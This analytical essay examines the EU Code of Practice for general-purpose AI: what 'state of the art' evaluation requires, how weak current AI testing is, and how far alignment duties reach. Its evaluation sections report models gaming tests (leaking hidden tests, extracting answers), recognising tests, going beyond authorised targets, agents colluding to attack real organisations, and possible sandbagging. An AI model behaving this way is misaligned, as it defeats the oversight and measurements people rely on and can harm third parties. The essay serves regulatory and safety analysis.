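Recital (a) makes the tasks marked "appropriate" harder than they look. In it, signatories recognise that a measure will "often" have to be state of the art or better to be appropriate, and that they can use something less advanced only if it "conclusively" rules out systemic risk. Under the glossary, a measure can be appropriate by following best practice, but the recital narrows the cases in which best practice is enough.

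"Conclusively" sets a high standard. Signatories could probably meet it for a model far too weak to cause the harm, such as one that cannot write a short working program even with expert help. A cautious reader would doubt that anyone can conclusively rule out cyber risk for a frontier model, in which case the exception would hardly ever apply to the companies that signed the Code. The word "often" also softens the recital, because it means that some appropriate measures don't require the state of the art even though a risk remains, but it is unclear which ones. The recital is also only an aid to interpretation, so a signatory does not break a commitment merely by falling short of it.

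Read literally, the exception does not cover tasks for which the chapter already requires "at least" the state of the art, since recital (a) deals with appropriate measures. For those tasks, the main way to do less is to show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that the provider knows well. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on state-of-the-art benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities. A provider must therefore run these benchmarks before it can skip the most demanding tests.

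Recital (f) concerns methods that nobody else uses yet. It encourages providers to improve on current safety methods, because finding the best ones "remains an evolving challenge". A provider that shows "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means should get credit for advancing the state of the art. So should one that uses precise methods, such as reducing the risk of biological weapons without making a model useless to biologists.

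Cost therefore matters indirectly, because a test that is no more accurate than the old one can still advance the state of the art if it is cheaper. But the provider has to show that the outcome is equal, and the natural way to do that is to run both tests for at least a while, so the savings come later.

Under the recital, such innovations also merit "consideration for wider adoption". When one company invents and publishes a better test, its competitors may have to catch up, and the company raises the standard for its own next model.

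### How the wording changed

The drafters reached these definitions in stages. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a Framework follows the state of the art if it "best reflects the relevant findings of research, technology, and experience" and includes "the best known procedures". It need not be the most detailed, thorough or conservative one, and companies should take other published frameworks into account. This definition is close to the one in ISO/IEC Guide 2, with the important difference that it omits "consolidated". It is also roughly what the final glossary calls best practice. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the drafters therefore made "state of the art" more demanding by about one level.

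The third draft, published in March 2025, did not use "state-of-the-art" in its commitment on the Framework, but its commitment on risk analysis called for "state-of-the-art model evaluations". The final text requires the Framework to be state-of-the-art and evaluations to be "at least" state-of-the-art. The words "at least" make clear that a provider may use something more advanced, which fits the new definition of "appropriate".

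The drafters also dropped the key performance indicators, some of which were numerical. One indicator in the second draft was the percentage of commitments for which a company's Framework described procedures, with a target of 100%. A company could have hit this target with poor procedures, so little was lost by dropping it. Without the indicators, though, the requirements depend more on vaguer terms such as "state of the art". LexisNexis (2025), a legal publisher, described the third draft as giving providers more flexibility in how they achieve the safety aims. The final wording on evaluation removed some of that flexibility.

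Recital (f) began as one of the drafters' working principles. In the second and third drafts, they favoured "less burdensome" alternatives and wrote that "we should support their wider adoption". In the final recital, the alternatives must achieve "greater efficiency", and their adoption only merits consideration. The final recital also adds a passage about preserving a model's beneficial abilities.

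It isn't known who pushed for these changes. The drafters received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, and held workshops with providers and meetings with member states and the European Parliament. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* attributes that draft's improvements to feedback on the previous one, without naming anybody. A note in the second draft on changes to the Framework mentions only "some respondents". Companies had an obvious interest in removing the indicators and in getting credit for cheaper methods, and safety researchers had an interest in the stricter definition, so they may have pushed for these changes, but that is a guess from their motives. The experts who led the work on the chapter wrote only that it had required "difficult trade-offs" and that they had faced legal constraints.

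### A worked example: three tests of cyber capability

Suppose ten companies provide models with systemic risk, and one wants to know whether its new model could help criminals attack a water company. It has three tests available. The tests and all the numbers are invented.

- **The exercise set** consists of 40 hacking puzzles. The model gets standard software and one attempt at each. All ten providers run it and accept it as the best routine test. The model solves 12.
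- **The network test** uses the same puzzles and a realistic copy of a company's computer network. Testers first train the model to stop refusing, build better software around it and allow many attempts. Two providers and a government institute have published consistent results with it. The model now solves 26 of the 40 puzzles and gets through most of the network.
- **The adaptive test** is the company's own invention. A program generates a new network for each run and changes its defences as the model attacks. It ranks three older models in the same order as the network test does, at a tenth of the cost. Nobody else has tried it.

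| Test | Level in the Code | Standardised under Article 55? | State of the art under the standardisation request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise set | Best practice | Yes, unless this requires a formal standard | Yes |
| Network test | State of the art | Yes, if others can repeat the published protocol | Probably not, since few providers use it |
| Adaptive test | Beyond the state of the art, if it works | Doubtful, because each run differs | No |

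Suppose the company has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can solve half of the puzzles. The model solves 30% under the routine conditions and 65% with serious elicitation. If the company tested only under the routine conditions, it would release the model without those safeguards. It would also breach Measure 3.2 of the Code, which requires at least state-of-the-art evaluations.

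The company meets the standard if it runs the network test. It may use the adaptive test instead, because "at least" permits something better, but then it must be able to show that the adaptive test is better. Ranking three models in the right order is encouraging but falls well short of proof. If the AI Office isn't convinced, the company will have no other evaluation to rely on, so it would be wise to run both tests on this model. Measure 10.1 also requires the company to keep a record of why it chose an innovative method. It could save the program and settings for each run so that others can recreate the same networks, which would help answer the objection that the adaptive test isn't standardised.

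Now suppose that the company has a much smaller model, which solves none of the 40 puzzles. Recital (a) suggests that a simple method is enough when it conclusively rules out the risk, but this result shows only that the model is probably weak. A model that could really solve 7% of such puzzles would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 40, assuming the puzzles are equally hard and the attempts independent. A criminal who used it against 100 similarly difficult targets could expect about seven successes. Better elicitation might also reveal abilities that the test missed.

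The sensible reading is that a test stays at the forefront until a better one exists, however many companies use it. If, a year later, all ten providers have adopted the network test and accept it as the best available, it is best practice. Read literally, the glossary would then exclude it from the state of the art, which "goes beyond best practice", and every provider would fail Measure 3.2 by running the best test available. The drafters cannot have meant that, and the chapter's recital on interpretation directs readers to the chapter's purpose.

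If other researchers meanwhile confirm that the adaptive test finds dangers that the network test misses, a better test exists. Under Measure 7.6, a material improvement in evaluation methods is one example of a reason to revisit the report on a model already on the market. The company may then have to test its model again, and so may its nine competitors, whose models had passed the network test.

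## Is there a settled state of the art in evaluating AI models?

Evaluators of real models can seldom be sure which test is at the forefront or what its score means, though both were clear in the invented example of the three hacking tests. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism, and even those tests appeared to lack validity. Testing has expanded a great deal since then, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, still found open questions about the state of the science and the independence of the field.

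The evidence from 2026 shows problems with elicitation (Appendix 3.2) and with all three of the Code's tests of rigour: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility (Appendix 3.1). These problems appear even in work by some of the most careful evaluators.

### One model, three results

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before its release in the summer of 2026. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and runs the model on the same tasks.

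METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

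| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. That result is so uncertain because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

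The Code's glossary lists detailed inspection of a model's attempts as one way to show internal validity. METR found the cheating by inspecting the attempts. A less careful tester could have published a single figure of over 270 hours and appeared more certain. METR's evaluation was therefore probably close to the best possible at the time, but it produced no usable number.

This means that the best available evaluation may not show a provider how dangerous its model is. The provider could still satisfy Article 55(1)(a), which applies to the protocols and tools, but it would have to estimate the risk from other evidence. METR, for example, used other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That inference seems reasonable, but it depends on expert judgement and on figures from the model's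 developer.

METR has since added much longer tasks to its test suite. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports the new results, still describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Benchmarks with broken questions

METR could see that its measurement had failed, but years may pass before anybody checks the questions in a public benchmark. Developers of leading models widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, to report progress in coding. Coding tests matter for systemic risk because the Code lists the capability to automate AI research among the sources of such risk.

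OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its older models did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required details that the problem description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions. Others checked for features that the description didn't specify.

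That is about 82 faulty problems out of 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The remaining differences between leading models were therefore weak evidence of which could program better.

The models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI examined one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The best score on the benchmark had risen by six percentage points, or 30 problems, in the previous six months. Memory could account for a gain of that size, though this doesn't prove that it did.

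In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

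The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% corresponds to 587 solved tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so at least about 75 of the solved tasks were broken. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. The benchmark therefore overstated capability in some places, though it understated it in others.

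A provider that ran SWE-Bench Pro in March 2026 could have cited a leading competitor's recommendation of the benchmark. An authority should judge that choice by what experts knew in March, not by the faults OpenAI found later. The provider would have a much weaker case if it still relied on the benchmark after OpenAI published its audit.

### Test results and behaviour outside the test

A sound benchmark may still be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use, a concern the Code covers under external validity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often AI agents independently complete real research tasks at the company. Success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Yet even the lowest of METR's estimates for Sol in June implied a 50% success rate on tasks of more than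 eleven hours.

These figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI used different tasks and estimated their length differently. They still suggest that anyone who used the time horizon to forecast performance at work would have overestimated that performance several times over. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes much of the gap to benchmark designers choosing tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

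METR's update of November 2026 partly addresses this criticism by including tasks that require judgement. In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Tests can make a model look safer than it is, as well as overestimate its capability, which a cautious regulator might tolerate. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper Anthropic published on 13 November 2026, which says that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model that immediately refuses a dangerous request may still help a user who reframes it gradually over a long conversation.

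Apollo Research, a British evaluation organisation, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that advanced models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's safety documentation of November 2026 reports more signs of this in its newest model than in the previous one. This makes good results in particular less reliable. For example, after its agents attacked a real company in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards and that the newer Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the kind of situation that OpenAI was testing for, and these results alone do not show which.

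METR made a similar point about Sol. It found the model's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. It added that ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

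The Code's elicitation rule requires providers only to "minimise" the risk of such deception, so they can comply without eliminating it. But if the available techniques are weak, providers should give less weight to a clean result when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### How hard to try

A model's score also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar interactive puzzles to test how quickly a system learns. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, which rival developers cannot use.

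ARC-AGI-3 does not test for dangerous capabilities, but a gap of this size in a hacking test could decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Appendix 3.2 would require something like the adapted software there, but the neutral software is better for comparing models from different companies. A provider can avoid this conflict by running the test with both and reporting both results, as long as it bases its safety decision on the higher one.

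Evaluators also have not agreed on how much effort is enough. The Code's minimum is to match the relevant misusers. This works fairly well for criminals, whose skills and budgets evaluators can estimate from past cases, but the comparison gives no guidance for a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

### Who can repeat the test

Other people can reproduce results on a public benchmark with enough effort. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, describes how it reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4. It used OpenAI's own agent program, fixed faults in the testing framework, and documented its hardware because the infrastructure may affect scores. But OpenAI later found that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. A result can therefore be reproducible and still wrong, which is presumably why the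 Code also requires validity.

Reproduction is much harder when the evidence is confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much is missing, but they cannot check the analysis.

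The Code accepts disclosure to the AI Office in place of publication, so an evaluation that no outside scientist can repeat may still meet Appendix 3.1 if the AI Office has the staff to repeat it. In July 2025, the experts who led the chapter's drafting recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

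On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents in one of the institute's cyber evaluations had used their internet access to take "sustained action against real people" beyond their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing the design of its tests.

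The Code treats containment mainly as a matter of security. Appendix 4.4 lists sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model) as a way to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. Appendix 3, on evaluations, mentions security only in connection with evaluators' access. Strictly speaking, the duty to evaluate at the state of the art does not include a duty to contain the model.

There is a good argument that the state of the art in evaluation should include containment. An agent that gets out of its test environment can look for the answers or the scoring rules, and the test then no longer measures what its designers intended. The Hugging Face attack was both a security failure and a failure of internal validity. After these incidents, a provider that ran a high-risk cyber evaluation with open internet access and no live monitoring would find it very hard to call that evaluation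 state of the art, however good its tasks were.

Containment can make a test less realistic, however. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it, a choice consistent with the Code's elicitation rule. An agent that cannot download a common hacking tool may fail where a criminal using the same model would succeed. Evaluators can copy the useful parts of the internet into the sandbox, or allow limited access under supervision, but nobody has yet shown how much these substitutes reduce the tests' accuracy.

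### What evaluators agree on

Evaluators do agree on several points of method. They should test a version of the model with few safeguards, so that refusals don't hide its abilities. OpenAI gave METR such a version of Sol and the model's raw reasoning text, and Appendix 3.4 of the Code calls for similar access. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also treats it as established that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use.

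Capability thresholds are another point of agreement. Companies decide in advance which abilities would trigger stronger safeguards, and test whether a new model has them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for AI self-improvement. The Code also requires providers to define risk tiers in advance. But each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies can rate equally capable models differently.

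Most people in the field now also accept that outsiders should take part in evaluations. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. Among other conditions, the letter calls for companies not to own the evaluators or make payment depend on the findings, and for evaluators to keep full editorial control.

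This is stricter than the Code, which requires external evaluators to be free from the provider's control "in reaching conclusions" but doesn't mention publishing them. When METR tested Sol, OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR reported that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The evaluation would probably count as independent under the Code but not under the letter's conditions.

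In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Apollo Research will look at whether models could covertly work against their developers. Critics thought the access too narrow. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. It also reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and left much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

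OpenAI said there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This claim is convenient for the company, but it seems to be true. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, then report publicly. Apollo hopes others will adopt the design. Reporting standards are at a similar stage. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists what a company should disclose about its chemical and biological evaluations, but companies don't have to follow it.

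### Risk by risk

The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. The ratings below are a judgement based on the evidence above, and another reader could reasonably rate some of them one step higher or lower.

| Risk | Is there a best method? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes, in outline | Containment makes tests less realistic, and benchmarks quickly become too easy |
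| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Several competing methods | Nobody can safely test the harm itself |
| Harmful manipulation | Competing methods for persuasion, none for the wider risk | Study participants know they are in a study |
| Loss of control | Competing methods for capabilities, none for tendencies | The model may behave differently in a test |

Cyber evaluation is the most settled area. A hacking attempt usually either works or fails, so it is easy to score. The recognisable best method is to take a version of the model with few safeguards, give it good tools and many attempts against realistic, isolated targets, and supervise the tests live. The choice of individual test is less settled. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, so that benchmark can no longer distinguish Astra from more capable models. An authority could still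 fairly criticise a provider that relied on quiz questions about hacking.

For biological and chemical weapons, evaluators use question sets, tests by experts, and studies that compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. These studies come closest to measuring how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already do, but they are slow and expensive. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A good study of people learning laboratory skills could easily take longer, and by then the provider may have a newer model. The cheaper tests are hard to interpret. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biological tests, which could be due to a real decline, chance or deliberate underperformance.

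The Code's description of harmful manipulation includes targeting large populations, especially over many exchanges and where people cannot detect the influence. Researchers can measure whether a conversation with a model changes someone's opinion, and can compare the model with a human persuader. But participants have normally agreed to take part, and results from a few hundred volunteers do not show what would happen to an electorate. OpenAI's published ratings for its newest models cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and self-improvement, but not manipulation, so there is no common threshold to test against.

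Evidence about loss of control concerns both a model's capabilities and its tendencies. Evaluators can measure whether a model is capable of escaping human control or doing AI research by itself. METR's time horizon is the leading method for part of this, though it gave no robust result for Sol. No test before release can currently show with confidence whether a model would tend to use such capabilities against its developers, which is why METR wants access to companies' internal systems.

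A provider can breach Article 55(1)(a) by choosing a plainly worse test than the ones available, or by leaving a subject untested because all the tests for it are poor, but not by failing to use a method that doesn't exist. The Code's recital (g) also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that nobody can assess completely from the available data. Under that principle, a provider that finds no sign of dangerous tendencies would have to treat the result as inconclusive and choose its safeguards accordingly.

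## How much alignment and risk mitigation can be required when the methods are immature?

Nobody can yet test with confidence whether a model would act against its developers, so it is also hard to show that a safeguard has solved the problem. Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act nevertheless requires providers of models with systemic risk to mitigate that risk, with no exception for risks that lack a proven remedy. How much this demands depends on which of three readings the AI Office and the courts adopt:

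- On the *consensus reading*, a provider only has to use methods that the field accepts. For alignment there are few of these, so the law can require little.
- On the *outcome reading*, the state of the art determines how hard a provider must try, and a separate test determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider whose best methods fall short must hold the model back.
- On the *reasons reading*, a provider must choose its methods, justify and document the choice, and revise it as knowledge improves. The AI Office examines the reasoning, and a well-reasoned choice complies even if the safeguard turns out to be weak.

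The outcome reading resembles the floor reading of Article 9 for high-risk systems. But Article 55, unlike Article 9, contains no test of acceptable risk, so for models the test comes from the Code of Practice.

### Misalignment as a source of risk

Appendix 1.3 of the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter lists "misalignment with human intent" and misalignment with human values as possible sources of systemic risk, along with tendencies such as power-seeking and collusion with other models. Appendix 1.4 lists four risks that every signatory must assess. One is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and misalignment is one of its listed causes.

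A signatory therefore has to assess misalignment even though the science is young, but it does not have to respond with alignment work. Appendix 1.3 also counts access to tools and the level of human oversight among the sources of risk, so a provider can lower the risk by giving the model fewer tools, keeping people closely involved in its work, or not releasing the model.

Under Measure 4.1, signatories must define risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and signatories may also include the model's tendencies. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. A company could therefore base its tiers for loss of control on how much AI research a model can do without help, and never set a threshold for misalignment. Relying on capabilities is sensible while tests of capability work better than tests of tendencies.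 It also means that alignment is considered mainly after a model has reached a worrying tier, when the company has to justify its claim that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

### If the field has agreed on nothing

The best argument for the consensus reading is legal certainty. The Commission can fine model providers, and EU law requires rules that carry penalties to be clear enough that companies know what they have to do. If experts disagree about whether a method works, an authority that fines a company for not using it takes a side in a scientific dispute.

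An immature method can also make matters worse. Measure 7.3 of the Code gives the example of training a model on instances of undesirable behaviour, which could make such behaviour harder to identify later. A company that adopted this method under legal pressure might end up with a model that only appears safer.

Experts do seem to agree on some measures. In the survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce the risk, and up to 98% thought such audits technically feasible. Audits and incident reporting were among eight measures that stood out across four areas of risk.

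The experts agreed substantially, but mostly about how to supervise developers. An audit, for example, can reveal that a model is misaligned without reducing the misalignment. The survey also recorded experts' expectations in 2024, which are weaker evidence than a trial of the measures. For techniques that change what a model tends to do, the factual premise of the consensus reading may well be right.

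The legal conclusion does not follow from that premise. Article 55(1)(b) does not mention the state of the art, so its wording gives a provider no basis for limiting its mitigation duty to accepted methods. The Code is even harder to reconcile with the consensus reading, because its definition of "appropriate" includes methods beyond the state of the art and Measure 5.1 lists "other emerging safety mitigations" among its examples.

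The chapter's precautionary recital (g) also counts against the consensus reading. In EU law, the precautionary principle lets authorities act against a serious risk before scientists have established its full extent. Loss of control fits that description better than any other risk in the Code.

The recital is less useful for deciding which safeguard a company needs. Its one concrete instruction is that signatories should extrapolate from current trends in the adoption and development of models when identifying risks. A company cannot cite missing data to justify ignoring a risk, but the AI Office would struggle to derive a duty to use a particular alignment method from this recital.

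The consensus reading has more support for high-risk systems, where it matches the ceiling reading of Article 8(1), but the floor reading of that article is better.

### What the Commission did about marking AI content

The Commission has already had to deal with immature methods in another part of the Act. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text so that machines can recognise them as artificial, and the marking has to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. On 10 June 2026 the Commission published a separate code of practice on how to mark such content.

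The code's drafters concluded that no single marking technique meets all four requirements under the current state of the art, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice* (2026). Signatories must still use at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as metadata (information attached to the file) and a watermark hidden in the content itself.

The first draft, from December 2025, required several layers from everybody. The final version, according to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* (2026), accepts one layer for systems in closed, physically controlled environments and for free-form text that can't carry metadata. Signatories may also use a different technique, or only one, if they can prove to the authorities that it works equally well. Forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation instead of a deliberate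 mark, became optional because it is not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements.

In the marking code, the drafters therefore required signatories to combine techniques that each worked in part, but required nothing where a technique did not work well enough. The same distinction is useful for alignment. A provider with several partial safeguards should not be able to justify using only one by arguing that none is perfect, but the AI Office should not insist on a method that has yet to show any reliable effect.

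The precedent has limited legal force. When the marking code appeared, the Commission and the member states' AI Board still had to assess it before it could serve as a formal compliance tool (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). Garina still expects it to become the main reference point and thinks that companies that do not sign may face greater scrutiny.

Article 50(2) requires marking to be effective "as far as this is technically feasible", taking cost into account, so lawmakers accepted that some artificial images would go unrecognised, but Article 55(1)(b) has no such limit. An unmarked image also does far less damage than a model that nobody can shut down. The marking code is a good reason to require providers of frontier models to use several safeguards, but a poor reason to let them stop at two.

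### Holding the model back

The outcome reading has the clearest basis in the Code. Under Measure 4.2, signatories will "only proceed" with the development, release or use of a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, signatories must first take measures to make them acceptable, then assess them again. These measures include further safeguards and, as necessary, restricting the release, cancelling it, or withdrawing a model that is already on the market.

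Measure 4.2 contains no exception for a company that has done everything the state of the art offers. Commitment 5 is consistent with this, since it requires safety mitigations "to ensure" that the risks are acceptable. Even the best safeguard in the world would not fulfil it if the remaining risk were unacceptable.

Article 93 of the Act similarly allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawmakers would have needed this power against careless companies anyway, so it doesn't prove that a careful provider may have to withdraw its model. But the article does not exempt a provider that used the best methods available.

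The main weakness of the outcome reading is that each company sets the standard its own safeguards must meet. Measure 4.1 lets each signatory choose its own tiers and criteria, and no authority sets an acceptable probability of losing control of a model. A company that finds its safeguards inadequate could therefore loosen its criteria instead of improving the safeguards.

Measure 4.1 makes this harder. The company must justify how its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and it must include a safety margin for what it doesn't know. The margin has to cover possible improvements in the model after the assessment, errors in the tests, and safeguards that people circumvent or the model subverts. The margin must also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been, so a company whose earlier predictions were too optimistic needs a wider one.

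The safety margin for a risk as uncertain as loss of control could be so wide that no frontier model would pass. A company that always had to assume the top of a range as wide as METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol might never release a model. A court would probably reject that result, because the Act regulates these models on the assumption that companies will sell them, and recital (c) of the chapter requires proportionate assessment and mitigation. "Acceptable" probably means something close to what the Kalkar judges required of nuclear reactors, although nobody has converted that standard into a number.

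The outcome reading is also weaker for providers that haven't signed the Code. Article 55(1)(b) requires them to "mitigate" risks, which ordinarily means to reduce them, perhaps only in part. The AI Office could reply that a duty to mitigate a possible catastrophe is pointless if a token reduction satisfies it. That is a reasonable interpretation of the Act's purpose, but a non-signatory would have a credible argument in court that partial reduction is enough.

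### Giving reasons

Even if nobody knows which safeguards are good enough, the law can require companies to think carefully about their choices and explain them. This makes the reasons reading attractive, and much of the Code supports it.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report, although it can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe each safety mitigation and its limitations, and compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full capability. For its most capable models, the signatory must normally update the report at least every six months. It must also keep a record of its key decisions.

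In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. The format suits immature methods because critics can challenge a particular step, such as the assumption that a monitor would notice attempted sabotage. It has a weakness when the author is a company that wants to release the model, because the company also decides which dangers the argument covers.

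Companies already explain themselves in this way. OpenAI has described how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). The article appeared on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that such accounts leave out the most important part, which is the positions developers take on what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. In her view, developers are neither held accountable for these positions nor required to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing any of them.

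Her claim about disclosure is too strong for signatories, who must justify their criteria for acceptable risk to the AI Office and document "key decisions" in risk assessment and mitigation under Measure 10.1. But they can keep these records in any form and hand them over only on request, and the public gets summaries at most. Two companies could make opposite choices about when to stop testing and describe them so differently that nobody would notice. A common format would help, whichever reading is correct.

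Treating the reasons reading as a complete account would make Measure 4.2 almost meaningless. Suppose a company honestly reports that its safeguards would probably fail if the model persistently tried to evade them, explains why it knows of nothing better, and releases the model anyway. Even if its documents were excellent, the company would have proceeded with a model whose risks were not acceptable, which Measure 4.2 forbids.

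The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) gives some idea of how its officials might resolve the conflict. The report interprets a different part of the Code, Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for risk. It applies the methods EU lawyers use for legislation, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have practical effect.

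These methods favour the outcome reading of Measure 4.2. The word "only" sets a condition. The surrounding measures provide the analysis the decision depends on and the safeguards that follow from it, and the chapter's purpose is to keep systemic risks acceptable. If documentation were enough, the condition would have no practical effect in the cases where it matters most. The documents still matter as evidence of whether the company has met the condition.

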